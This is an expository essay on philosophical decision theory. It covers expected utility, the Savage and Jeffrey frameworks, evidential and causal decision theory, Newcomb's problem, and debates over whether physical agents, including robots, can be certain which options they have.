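# Whether decision theories that treat choices as causal interventions describe physical agents

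## What do decision models assume about options and choices?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires affect its choices. The agent is usually a person, but the same mathematics applies to robots. A decision model lists the agent's options, assigns each a number for how good it looks given the agent's beliefs and desires, and picks the option with the highest number. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and designers of artificial agents use such models.

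Most decision models start from a list of options that the agent can have simply by choosing, and many of them treat the choice as affecting the world without having been caused by anything in it. These assumptions leave out facts about physical agents such as people, animals and robots. An arm can fail to rise after its owner has decided to raise it, and the decision itself has causes in the owner's brain and further back.

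### Expected utility

An agent rarely knows what an option will lead to, but it has credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. It also values some outcomes more than others, and an outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence that each will occur.

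In *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum considers someone with credence 0.3 in rain who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet has utility −10, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has utility −1, and the other two outcomes have utility 0. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7, and leaving it has 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3. Someone who maximises expected utility therefore takes the umbrella, even though a dry day is more likely.

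Utility differs from money. Titelbaum imagines a traveller late at night who needs exactly $1 for the bus and has no money. A stranger offers either a dollar or a fair coin toss that pays $2.02 or nothing. The toss is worth $1.01 on average, but if the traveller assigns 100 units of utility to the dollar, 102 to $2.02 and 0 to nothing, the toss has an expected utility of only 51, so the dollar is the better choice.

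Such numbers can come from comparisons among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes someone who would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. If this person is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

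### What an option is: Savage and Jeffrey

An act is what an agent does, such as raising an arm, whereas an option is an item that a decision model lists as available and assigns an expected utility. An act can fail to happen even after the agent has decided on it. Theorists disagree about what sort of mathematical object an option should be, and the two main answers come from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

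Savage starts with states of the world, which are the things the agent is unsure about and cannot control, and with outcomes, which are the things it cares about. An option is a function from states to outcomes. Leaving the umbrella at home, for instance, is the function that assigns "wet walk" to rain and "easy walk" to no rain. (Savage calls these functions "acts", which is unfortunate, since they are options in the sense just given.) The expected utility of an option $f$ is

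$$U(f)=\sum_i u(f(s_i))\,P(s_i),$$

where $P(s_i)$ is the agent's credence in state $s_i$. Tables with options down the side and states along the top have been the standard way to set out a decision ever since, as Thoma notes.

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among functions from states to outcomes obey certain axioms, those preferences determine a single probability function for its beliefs and a utility scale for its desires. The proof requires preferences over every such function, including absurd ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that nobody could choose, because it assigns "miserable wet stroll" to both rain and dry weather.

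The theory also needs the states to be independent of the options. Titelbaum borrows the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing has utility 20 without studying and 18 after studying, while failing has utility −3 without studying and −5 after studying. Not studying is better by 2 whether the student passes or fails, so the student concludes that there is no point in studying. This ignores that studying makes passing more likely. Savage's reply is to redefine the states so that they do not depend on the option, but Jeffrey worried that agents may not always be able to find such states.

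Jeffrey's own approach makes options, states and outcomes all propositions. To choose an option is to make a proposition true, and the formula weights each state by the agent's credence in it given the option:

$$EU(A)=\sum_i P(S_i\mid A)\,U(A\ \&\ S_i).$$

Suppose the student's credence in passing is 0.8 if they study and 0.3 otherwise. Studying then scores 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × (−5) = 13.4 and idleness scores 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−3) = 3.9, so the bad argument fails. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, the system was originally meant to handle states that depend on what the agent does without using causal concepts.

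Jeffrey's framework also differs in that "the human agent is taken to be part of nature" (Jeffrey, quoted in Schwarz 2020, *Objects of Choice*). "I will take the umbrella" is a proposition like "it will rain", and the agent can have a credence in either. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, which compares Jeffrey's framework with Savage's, counts this in Jeffrey's favour. It argues that a model of an agent in the physical world should be able to represent everything the agent can think about itself, and should not require the agent to rank things it takes to be impossible. Savage's framework meets neither requirement.

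Jeffrey's framework has its own drawbacks. The agent seems to view its options from the outside, as a third person would, and without extra conditions its preferences no longer determine a single probability function, which economists who want to infer beliefs from choices dislike. These drawbacks seem acceptable when the question is about physical agents. But the framework does not specify which propositions the agent has the power to make true, and only that power distinguishes "I will take the umbrella" from "it will rain." Nor does it dictate a rule for choosing. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out that one can state both causal and evidential rules within it.

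### Conditioning and intervening

The difference between those rules is easiest to see when an act is correlated with an outcome it does not cause. Suppose that a gene disposes people both to smoke and to develop cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed a hypothesis of this type about real cigarettes, but it is false.

A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, together with probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. Here the graph is

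smoking ← gene → cancer

with no arrow between smoking and cancer. Let 30% of people carry the gene. Carriers smoke with probability 0.8 and everyone else with probability 0.2. Carriers get cancer with probability 0.9 and everyone else with probability 0.1, whether or not they smoke. Among 1,000 people the expected numbers are as follows.

| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
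|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers (300) | 240 | 216 | 60 | 54 |
| Others (700) | 140 | 14 | 560 | 56 |
| Everyone (1,000) | 380 | 230 | 620 | 110 |

Conditioning means revising probabilities after learning a fact, including the probabilities of its causes. Conditioning on someone smoking leaves only the 380 smokers. Of these, 230 get cancer, so P(cancer | smoke) is about 0.61. Of the 620 non-smokers, 110 get cancer, so P(cancer | not smoke) is about 0.18. The difference arises entirely because smoking is a sign of the gene, which about 63% of smokers carry, compared with about 10% of non-smokers.

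An intervention sets a variable from outside the causal model, so that its usual causes no longer influence it. Imagine an experimenter who makes people smoke or abstain on the toss of a coin. The gene now has no say in who smokes. In the graph, one deletes the arrow from gene to smoking and leaves the rest alone. Learning that someone in the experiment smokes indicates nothing about the gene, whose probability stays at 0.3, and so

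$$P(\text{cancer}\mid do(\text{smoke}))=0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.1=0.34.$$

The figure for an intervention to abstain is also 0.34, as it should be if smoking is harmless. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who recalls introducing it in 1993 as Set(X = x) (Pearl 2015).

Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* illustrates the same contrast with a medical example. People who take a supplement may get a disease less often only because they care about their health and exercise more. The correlation would then vanish in a controlled trial, because taking the supplement as part of the trial doesn't indicate any special concern for health.

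An insurer who learns that an applicant smokes should use 0.61, and an experimenter who hands out the cigarettes should use 0.34. It is an open question which figure someone should use when deciding whether to smoke.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses Jeffrey's formula as a rule for choice, ranking options by their expected utility conditional on being chosen. If smoking brings a pleasure worth 1 and cancer has utility −100, the expected utility is 1 − 60.5 = −59.5 for smoking and −17.7 for abstaining, so EDT favours abstaining.

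Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks options by what they are expected to bring about, holding fixed what the choice does not affect. Since the choice cannot affect the gene, the probability of cancer is 0.34 either way. Smoking gets 1 − 34 = −33 and abstaining gets −34, so CDT favours smoking by 1, the value of its pleasure. Titelbaum agrees with CDT in a parallel case, where drinking a third cocktail is a sign of an addictive personality, and quotes Brian Skyrms's verdict that abstaining would be "a futile attempt to manipulate the cause by suppressing its symptoms."

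There are several ways to write CDT down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces one to a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis, which proposed to replace the probability of a state given an option with the probability of a conditional: if I were to do this, that state would obtain. Lewis's own version, from 1981, works with hypotheses $K_i$ about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does:

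$$EU(A)=\sum_i P(K_i)\,U(K_i\ \&\ A).$$

The weights $P(K_i)$ are the agent's credences before it takes the option into account, so an option can't look better merely because choosing it would be good news. In the smoking case there are two hypotheses, gene and no gene, with weights 0.3 and 0.7, and the formula again gives −33 and −34. The graph version gets these numbers by deleting an arrow, while Lewis's version gets them without using the concept of an intervention. This difference bears on Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour's suggestion that evidential and causal theorists disagree only about whether choices are interventions.

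### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the most famous case in which the two theories diverge, and Nozick (1969) presented it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this.

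| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick asks the reader only to have enormous confidence in the predictor. Let the accuracy be 99%, whichever choice the agent makes, and let utility equal dollars. EDT conditions on the choice:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

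With these payoffs, EDT favours taking only one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

CDT holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, because nothing the agent does now can change them. In *IDT again*, Schwarz lays out two causal hypotheses, that the box is empty and that it holds the million. If the agent's credence in the million is $q$, taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000 × q$ dollars and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000 × q + 1,000$ dollars, so taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever $q$ is.

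Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both. Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so tend to leave with a million, while people who take both tend to leave with a thousand. Causal theorists usually answer that the set-up rewards irrationality. They can even grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that before the predictor acts it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking both is rational once the boxes are in place.

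The textbook chapter *Intervention* draws the natural graph for this case, in which a person's character influences both their choice and the evidence the predictor uses, much as the gene influences both smoking and cancer. On that reading, the predictor can be accurate about a physical agent's choice without being superhuman, because the choice has causes and the predictor has found some of them. Two people who think alike are in a similar position when each decides separately whether to cooperate with the other, since each one's choice is evidence about the other's but doesn't influence it.

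### The two assumptions

The known-options assumption is that the agent is certain which options it has and can realise any of them by deciding to. It is easy to miss because it is built into the layout of the decision table. The umbrella table has a row for taking the umbrella, in which the person walks out with an umbrella whatever the weather. No cell covers the possibility that a housemate has borrowed it. One can add a column for that possibility and relabel the row "reach for the umbrella", but the model still assumes that the person can reach. Savage's and Jeffrey's frameworks usually include this assumption, as do EDT and CDT.

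The intervention assumption is that a choice can be evaluated as if it had effects but no causes within the model. CDT makes this assumption explicitly when it deletes the arrow into the choice. Savage's tables come close to it, since their states do not vary with the option. EDT does not make the assumption, so a smoker who follows EDT treats smoking as evidence about the gene. A causal theorist can accept that choices have causes, but must hold that those causes make no difference to which option is best. That position is harder to defend when the agent believes determinism, the thesis that the laws and the complete state of the world at one time fix its state at every other time.

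An agent can satisfy one assumption and violate the other. A gambler may know exactly which bets are available and still be thoroughly predictable. A patient waking from an anaesthetic may not know whether trying to move a leg will work, while nobody has any evidence about whether the patient will try.

### What a decision model is for

Whether a false assumption matters depends on what the model is for. Schwarz distinguishes three kinds of model: a descriptive model predicts or explains the choices people make, a normative model prescribes the choices they ought to make, and a constitutive model defines what it is to have certain beliefs and desires. On the constitutive reading, believing that it will rain and wanting to stay dry consists partly in being in a state that tends to make one pick up an umbrella. Schwarz adds that none of these readings requires the agent to calculate anything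 consciously.

An assumption can fail in one job and survive in another. The economist Maurice Allais supplied the standard example in 1953, and it concerns neither of the two assumptions above. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money makes both preferences maximise expected utility. That is plain trouble for the theory as a prediction, and psychologists and economists built new descriptive theories in response. It is much less clearly trouble for the theory as advice, because one can hold, as Savage's and Jeffrey's theories imply, that the pair of preferences is irrational. (Allais thought it perfectly rational.)

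The known-options assumption also matters more for some uses than for others. A forecast of how many commuters will take the bus is almost as accurate if it ignores the few who might be physically unable to board. The assumption can cause more serious errors in the constitutive use. Suppose someone stays in a chair during a fire alarm because she thinks her ankle is broken. An observer who assumes she knows she can walk out, and who infers her state of mind from her behaviour, will conclude that she does not believe there is a fire or does not mind burning.

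In Newcomb's problem, whether a model can treat the choice as an intervention, with no causes of its own, depends on what the model is for. The predictor needs a model that describes the agent, and one that left out the causes of the choice would be useless, because the predictor has only those causes to go on. The agent needs advice about which boxes to take, and a causal decision theorist can accept everything the predictor knows about the causes of the choice and still recommend taking both.

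## Can an agent be certain which options it has?

One argument, whose premises are hard to give up, holds that decision theory can determine what an agent ought to do only if the agent is certain of its options. The assumption that agents know their options may therefore be more than a simplification that a more careful model would drop, even though people are often wrong about what they can do.

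### The argument from "ought implies can"

People often judge a choice by the information the chooser had. A lost traveller should consult a map, even though it would be quicker to take the right turns without looking. Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, calls this perspectival evaluation. Its first premise is that agents with the same evidence ought to do the same thing, even if their circumstances differ in ways they can't detect.

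The second premise is that "ought" implies "can". Schwarz imagines Jones, who is lost in the woods with a map on his phone. Once it is clear that the battery is dead, it would be absurd to insist that Jones should consult the map. Here "can" means that everything the act requires is in place, both inside the agent and outside. This is stricter than the sense in which a pianist can play the piano when no piano is near.

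Suppose an agent ought to do something. By the first premise, every possible agent with the same evidence ought to do it too, and by the second, they all can. So the evidence by itself rules out being unable to do it.

If a chess player ought to move the bishop, no better move is available, so the player's evidence must also rule out better moves that the player has overlooked. The standards of utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and personal profit may select different acts as the one an agent ought to do, so the evidence must guarantee that each of these acts is available. The agent would therefore need a list of its abilities that is close to complete and certain, which nobody has.

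Some philosophers, including Peter Graham, Jonathan Way and Daniel Whiting, respond by denying that this sort of "ought" implies "can". Schwarz finds that unattractive because the implication would have to fail in everyday cases, not just exotic ones. Denying the first premise is no better, since what a person ought to do would then depend on facts they have no way of knowing, which perspectival evaluation was supposed to set aside.

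### The physician and the swapped drug

Schwarz looks for another solution using an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill is a physician whose patient has a minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve the symptoms. Of drugs B and C, one would cure the patient and the other would kill him, and Jill can't find out which is which. Suppose that a cure is worth 100, relief 80 and death −10,000. Drug A then has an expected value of 80, while B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−10,000) = −4,950. Jill ought to give drug A, even if B is the cure.

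In Schwarz's variant, someone has secretly thrown drug A away and filled its packet with C, the lethal drug, so Jill can no longer give drug A. Schwarz holds that she ought to give the drug in the packet marked A, which she can do and which is sensible on her evidence, even though it will kill the patient.

This suggests that "give drug A" was a poor description of Jill's option all along. Even when nobody has touched the packets, her evidence doesn't exclude a swap. If she has credence 0.0001 that someone has exchanged A and C, then giving the contents of packet A scores 0.9999 × 80 + 0.0001 × (−4,950), or about 79.5. "Give drug A" still scores 80, because the description guarantees that the drug is A. The difference is small, but a model that lists "give drug A" as her option leaves out a risk she should consider.

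It also isn't enough for Jill to know that she can do what is described. She knows that she can cure the patient, since one of B and C will do it, but she doesn't know which packet to open. If "cure the patient" were on her list, it would score 100 and beat everything else. An option is usable only if the agent knows which choice would amount to taking it.

So agents may not need to know all their abilities. It would be enough if everything they can do falls under some description that they know they can make true, but such descriptions are hard to find. The packet might be empty. Jill might have undiagnosed epilepsy and be about to have a seizure, in which case it is false that she ought to open any packet. Each doubt requires a description that assumes less, from giving drug A, to giving whatever is in the packet, to trying to open it. Schwarz thinks ordinary speakers don't go this far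 because they ignore far-fetched possibilities. "Jill ought to give drug A" is true in a conversation where nobody has raised the possibility of a swap, provided that no swap has happened.

### Pollock on action omnipotence

Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, arrives at a similar problem through cases where following the usual expected utility formula leads to bad choices. He uses "action omnipotence" to mean the assumption that agents can infallibly perform the acts they choose among.

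Suppose a person is choosing between a film and a book. The only way to get to the film is by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The film is worth 10, the book 6 and a wasted trip to the bus stop 0. The expected utility of going to the film is 10 despite the possible strike, because the formula averages only over what happens if the person goes, and nobody goes during a strike. But the expected utility of trying to go is only 5, so the person should stay in with the book, which is worth 6.

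Practical decision analysts would relabel the option as "try to go to the film", and for many purposes that works. Pollock describes an offer of $10 for wiggling the left index finger in ten minutes' time, or $100 for wiggling the right one, which is currently paralysed. If the options are wiggling one finger or the other, wiggling the right one ranks higher however unlikely it is to recover. If the options are trying to wiggle them, trying the right one correctly ranks higher only when the chance of success is above 10%.

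But Pollock denies that people can always try. Suppose that someone watches a wooden block burn to nothing in an incinerator and then hears a request to paint it red. According to Pollock, nothing this person could do would count as trying. There is also a delay between any decision and the act it concerns. A commander in a war game may plan to attack with an aeroplane that the enemy destroys first, and then there is no attempt to make. Pollock therefore calls an act $A$ infallibly performable only if

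$$P(A\mid \text{try } A)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{can try } A)=1,$$

and he concludes that no act meets both conditions.

His own remedy is to evaluate a conditional policy, "try to do $A$ if you can try to do $A$". The value of choosing $A$ becomes

$$P(\text{can try }A)\times\big[EU(\text{try }A)-EU(\text{nothing}\mid \text{can try }A)\big],$$

where "nothing" means trying none of the alternatives. The subtraction matters. Suppose that an agent gets $10 whatever happens, that $A$ would add $10 but has only a 50% chance of being possible to try, and that $B$ would certainly add $1. Multiplying each total by the chance of being able to try gives 0.5 × 20 = 10 for $A$ and 11 for $B$, which favours the wrong one. Pollock's formula gives 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 for $A$ and 1 for $B$.

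This formula has the advantage of allowing an agent to be unsure what it will be able to try. But the policy is now the option, and the formula assumes that the agent can adopt it. Pollock reports a doubt about whether an addicted smoker can literally decide to stop smoking. If that is doubtful, it is also doubtful whether the smoker can adopt the policy of trying to stop when possible.

### Five conditions on a list of options

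In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz asks what would make a list of options satisfactory. He counts a decision as available to an agent if some change in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. He treats options as propositions, as Jeffrey does, and considers five conditions.

- Ability: a proposition is an option only if some available decision would make it true.
- Cover: for everything the agent can make true, there is an option whose choice would make it true.
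- Maximality: a proposition is an option only if no other option entails it.
- Modal Certainty: a proposition is an option only if the agent has credence 1 that it can make it true.
- Deliberational Certainty: a proposition is an option only if the agent could rationally reach credence 1 in it merely by making a decision.

Ability and Cover make the list of options match what the agent can do. Without Ability, a hiker at a junction could count as irrational for not flying. Cover is needed because the list might otherwise include the path to the right but omit the one to the left.

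Maximality stops vague options from competing with specific ones. Schwarz imagines someone who will be rewarded for closing their eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them intentionally. It is sensible to keep them open. But if this person does close their eyes, they will probably do so unintentionally, so "close my eyes" has a high expected utility. Maximality excludes it if "intentionally close my eyes" is also an option, since intentionally closing one's eyes entails closing them.

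Jill's case shows how the two certainty conditions differ. "Cure the patient" can satisfy Modal Certainty, because she may be certain that one of her available decisions would cure him. It fails Deliberational Certainty, because no decision could make her certain that she is curing him. Schwarz thinks Deliberational Certainty has the better support. Elizabeth Anscombe observed that a person who decides to raise an arm seems to know, without looking, that the arm will go up. In Skyrms's models of deliberation and in standard models in artificial intelligence, the agent also becomes certain of the option it chooses.

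Requiring certainty matters even for acts like raising one's arms, which most people are extremely confident they can do, because a small doubt can have a large effect. Suppose someone has credence 0.001 that they have just become paralysed, which would have utility −10,000, and nothing else is at stake. If "raise my arms" is an option, it scores 0, because nobody who raises their arms is paralysed. Keeping them down scores −10 or worse. On this model, the person should raise their arms solely because they would hate to be paralysed. Schwarz points out that this problem affects both evidential and causal decision theory, since supposing that the arms go up excludes paralysis on either theory.

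Schwarz, however, doubts that agents must be certain of their options just because we judge them by their own perspective. An agent's beliefs and desires are surely part of its perspective, yet a rational agent can be unsure what it believes or wants. It isn't obvious why options should be different. This is a fair reply to the general argument, but it doesn't address the raised-arms example, where the bad advice follows directly from the arithmetic.

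### The marksman

The conditions conflict in an example of Jeffrey's. An experienced marksman aims at a distant target, adjusting his posture and the angle of his rifle to suit the wind and the quality of the weapon. In effect he is choosing among thousands of combinations of forces in his joints. Cover requires a separate option for each combination he could bring about. The certainty conditions require that he be certain he can take each option, and that he could become certain he is taking it just by deciding to. But he has no description of his joint positions, let alone thousands of descriptions that he is certain he could make true.

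Schwarz sees three problems with this. An agent's evidence can't justify credence 1 in a fact about its own body. An option has to be vague enough to leave out whatever the agent is unsure of, yet precise enough to differ from every other option. And whether the agent can make a proposition true depends on facts outside its mind, which it may not know.

Schwarz argues against the suggestion that the marksman only chooses to aim at the target and that unconscious processes handle the rest. He says that there are many ways of aiming, that the marksman has voluntary control over them, and that the marksman's goals and information explain why he points the rifle one way and not another.

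Elsewhere, in *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz says that someone who orders pasta in a restaurant doesn't deliberate about how to move the tongue and lips, and that a model of the choice between pasta and pizza can ignore those movements. A model can leave out fine distinctions that don't affect the outcome, such as exactly how the diner pronounces "pasta", but a tiny change in the angle of the marksman's rifle can make the difference between a hit and a miss.

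### Options as decisions and tryings

The doubts so far have mostly concerned muscles, packets and buses, so a natural fix is to define an agent's options as inner acts. Jordan Howard Sobel, Paul Weirich and James Joyce have proposed versions of this. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) argues that an agent's options at a given moment are exactly the decisions it can make then.

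Hedden's main example is Jane, a hiker who reaches a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and doing so would be best because it would save her a detour, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be bizarre to call her irrational for turning back. Hedden then adds a twin who has the same beliefs and desires but would fail to get across. If an agent's options were whatever she is able to do, Jane ought to ford the creek and her twin ought to go home, although neither can tell which of the two she is. Hedden concludes that an option must be something the agent can do and believes she can do, and that agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. "Ford the creek" can't meet all three requirements, but "decide to ford the creek" might.

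Whether an agent can be certain of its options depends on what it takes to be able to make a decision. Hedden borrows Michael Bratman's account, on which a person can decide to do something if and only if they don't believe the decision would be ineffective. This explains a puzzle of Gregory Kavka's, in which someone will receive a large sum for deciding now to drink a mildly harmful toxin in an hour, whether or not they then drink it. Most people seem unable to make that decision because they know they would change their minds. On Bratman's account, a person's beliefs alone determine which decisions they can make. So Jane and her twin can make the same decisions, and they know which ones as long as they know their own beliefs.

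The proposal also takes into account the effects of deciding itself. In another of Hedden's cases, someone would like to miss church but thinks that God punishes people who decide to stay away and spares those who oversleep. If oversleeping is likely enough, "stay at home" may look attractive, but "decide to stay at home" does not. Pollock regards this feature as a defect. He says that deciding to run for Congress might upset his wife, while running might not, because she would get excited about the campaign. The effects of the decision therefore seem a poor guide to whether he should run. Hedden's position seems stronger. If the decision would lead to a campaign, its expected utility already includes his wife's excitement. If it might not, Pollock should consider that risk before deciding.

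In *Trying without fail*, Holguín and Lederman (2024) defend tryings instead. They argue that a person can try to do something while certain of failure. Someone can push as hard as possible against a brick wall to prove that it won't fall, and the demonstration would be a fraud if they were only pretending to try. People asked to lift a rock while staying still may say they wouldn't know how to try, but most people asked to lift it with their minds will stare at it and scrunch up their faces. On this view, the person facing Pollock's incinerated block may not have thought of a way to try.

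Their central claim is that trying to try something is the same as trying it. It is hard to imagine someone who tries to try to lift the rock with their mind and fails even to try. If that is right, trying satisfies the first half of Pollock's definition, because nobody can try to try something and fail to try it. The claim doesn't secure the second half, because a person may faint or die before the moment comes and never try at all. It also doesn't help the marksman, who would now need thousands of different tryings that he can't tell apart.

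### Demons, phobias and doubts about one's own mind

A thought experiment derived from Harry Frankfurt's work on moral responsibility tests whether an agent can be certain of its inner options. A demon monitors a traveller's brain and will strike if it detects that the traveller is about to decide to turn left. The traveller doesn't know the demon is there. The traveller seems unable to decide to turn left, although nothing in their beliefs or desires would show this.

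Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to such a traveller. Suppose turning left looks best. It can't be that the traveller ought to decide to turn left, because they can't make that decision, and it can't be that they ought to decide on something that looks worse. So there is nothing they ought to decide, and the theory should cover only agents whom no demon disrupts.

Schwarz is inclined to restrict decision theory in the same way, but he thinks the example refutes Hedden's claim that an agent's mental states settle which decisions it can make. He also finds Bratman's account of being able to decide highly counterintuitive. The restriction has a drawback too, because whether the theory applies to a particular traveller now depends on whether there is a demon, which the traveller can't know. The traveller is now uncertain about whether they have a genuine decision problem,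 instead of about which options they have.

A mere suspicion makes the problem worse. Suppose the traveller thinks a demon might strike before a decision to turn left can form. That danger seems to be a reason not to move towards the decision, but the formula leaves it out. The decision happens only if no demon prevents it, so the probability of being struck, given that the traveller decides to turn left, is zero. The formula left out the bus strike and the paralysis for the same reason, even though the option is now an inner one.

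Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues against Hedden's restriction. Koon imagines deciding whether to invest some savings, spend them on lottery tickets, or jump into a woodchipper, with a guardian angel who would block only the decision to jump. If Koon buys the lottery tickets, the angel is no excuse for not investing. Hedden later narrowed the exemption to cases where a demon would block the option that looks best. Against this version, Koon replaces the angel with an imp that would block the decision to invest. Buying lottery tickets may now be excusable, but jumping into the woodchipper surely isn't, so some rational demands still apply.

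Koon also gives a more general argument that doesn't involve demons. For any person at any moment, there could be a mental duplicate whom an unseen bus is about to kill. The duplicate has no time left to decide, and so has no options. If agents in the same mental state must have the same options, then nobody ever has any. Koon concludes that options depend partly on the outside world and that people can always be mistaken about them. He proposes that an option is a complete combination of the smallest movements that a person can consciously control, and he argues that people may know their simple movements better than they know their possible decisions. This fits the marksman's fine control, but it gives up certainty. Koon admits another drawback. If the imp would have blocked investing, someone who buys lottery tickets instead has done what they ought to do, even though they believed that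 they had a better option.

Phobias seem to show, without anything supernatural, that an agent can be uncertain which options it has. Many philosophers, following Keith Lehrer, hold that a person with severe arachnophobia can't even try to touch a spider, and such a person may not know how severe the phobia is. Hedden can partly allow for this, since he accepts that a deep aversion might prevent a decision. The aversion is itself a mental state, so two people with the same desires would still have the same options, but they would know those options only if they knew how strong their aversions were. Schwarz doubts that phobias remove options at all. He thinks they work like other fears, by giving an option very low utility, so the arachnophobe could try to touch the spider but doesn't want to. If he is right, phobias are much weaker evidence than the demon.

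People can also be unsure what they have decided. Schwarz asks why someone who decides to turn left should become absolutely certain of having decided that, or even of having made a decision. The marksman is a harder case. He may in some sense decide to hold the rifle at three exact angles, but he doesn't know that he has decided this. If that decision were one of his options, he could be called irrational for failing to win a prize offered for deciding on those exact angles. Decisions therefore raise the same problems as overt acts.

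Certainty about inner options may still be reasonable for a practical reason. Schwarz considers how to design a robot that picks among motor commands, and asks how it would benefit from doubting whether a command was available. If the robot suspected that a demon would stop it from choosing a particular command, it could consider trying to choose that command, but then it would have to ask whether a demon might stop it from trying, and so on. A designer might as well let the robot take its commands for granted and be uncertain only about their effects. The robot would then be certain by design, without evidence. Schwarz builds his account of options on this idea, whereas Jeffrey gave up the certainty and used probabilities to represent what an agent chooses.

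## How can a model allow for acts that fail or are unknown?

In most decision models, choosing an option means becoming certain of it. Jeffrey proposes that a choice instead fixes probabilities for several acts that might result, none of which has to be 1. In Pollock's example of the film and the bus strike, deciding to go gives a probability of 0.5 to seeing the film and 0.5 to a wasted trip, so the possible strike correctly counts against going.

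### Choosing a probability distribution

Jeffrey modelled choice on his account of learning. Ordinary conditioning requires the agent to have become certain of some proposition, but experience often doesn't make the agent certain of one. In *Chapter 4: Decision*, Jeffrey describes running into David Dinkins, the mayor of New York, on Broadway. The police, the cameramen and a handshake left Jeffrey almost sure who it was, but he could not have expressed what he saw and heard in a sentence to condition on.

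His solution, now known as Jeffrey conditionalisation, lets experience change the probabilities of some propositions $C_i$, exactly one of which is true, without making any of them certain. Every other proposition $A$ then gets the probability

$$P_{\text{new}}(A)=\sum_i P_{\text{new}}(C_i)\,P_{\text{old}}(A\mid C_i).$$

Suppose someone has credence 0.4 that there are dark clouds outside, and thinks rain has a probability of 0.6 with dark clouds and 0.1 without. Their credence in rain is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. A glance through a dirty window raises their credence in dark clouds to 0.7, so their credence in rain becomes 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. The second calculation is correct only if the glance leaves the 0.6 and 0.1 unchanged, a condition Jeffrey calls rigidity.

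Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, quotes Jeffrey's account of choice, in which an agent may decide on an act best described as "changing the probabilities of two or more propositions". In the simplest case, the propositions are a good one and its negation, and Jeffrey says that the agent is trying to make the good one true. If the decision would bring that proposition's probability very close to 1, the agent believes it can make the proposition true. The options of ordinary decision models are therefore a limiting case. Jeffrey keeps the probability slightly below 1 because people can bungle an attempt or change their minds.

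The proposal also stops fear of paralysis from wrongly counting as a reason to raise one's arms. Deciding to raise them leaves the probability of paralysis at 0.001, so it scores −10, the same as keeping them down.

### Where do the probabilities come from?

Schwarz thinks that there is something deeply right about this model, but objects that it doesn't explain how an agent gets the probabilities. He imagines a robot that can send its motors a command to move left. Suppose that the command always works on a clear, dry floor, works half the time on a clear but slippery floor, and never works against a wall. The robot has credence 0.1 that there is a wall and, independently, 0.2 that the floor is slippery. The probability that it will move left if it sends the command is

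$$0.9\times0.8+0.5\times(0.9\times0.2)=0.81.$$

In Jeffrey's terms, the robot has the option of moving left with probability 0.81 and staying in place with probability 0.19. If it then learns something that raises its credence in a slippery floor to 0.8, the probability of moving left falls to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.54. The robot now has a different option, although its motors and the command have not changed. Jeffrey's model has no rule for deriving either number from the robot's beliefs about walls and floors.

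A programmer could build the formula into the robot. Schwarz thinks this would be too inflexible, because the robot should be able to discover for itself when the command works. With a fixed formula, it could never learn that new tyres had improved its grip.

Rigidity is another difficulty, because Herrmann shows that the condition for learning can't simply be applied to acts, and notes that Jeffrey didn't discuss rigidity for acts. For example, if the robot stays in place without sending the command, its credence in a wall remains 0.1. If it sends the command and stays in place, that credence should rise to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. So staying in place is different evidence about the wall depending on whether the robot sent the command. If pushing against a wall damages the motors, the model must distinguish pushing from sitting idle.

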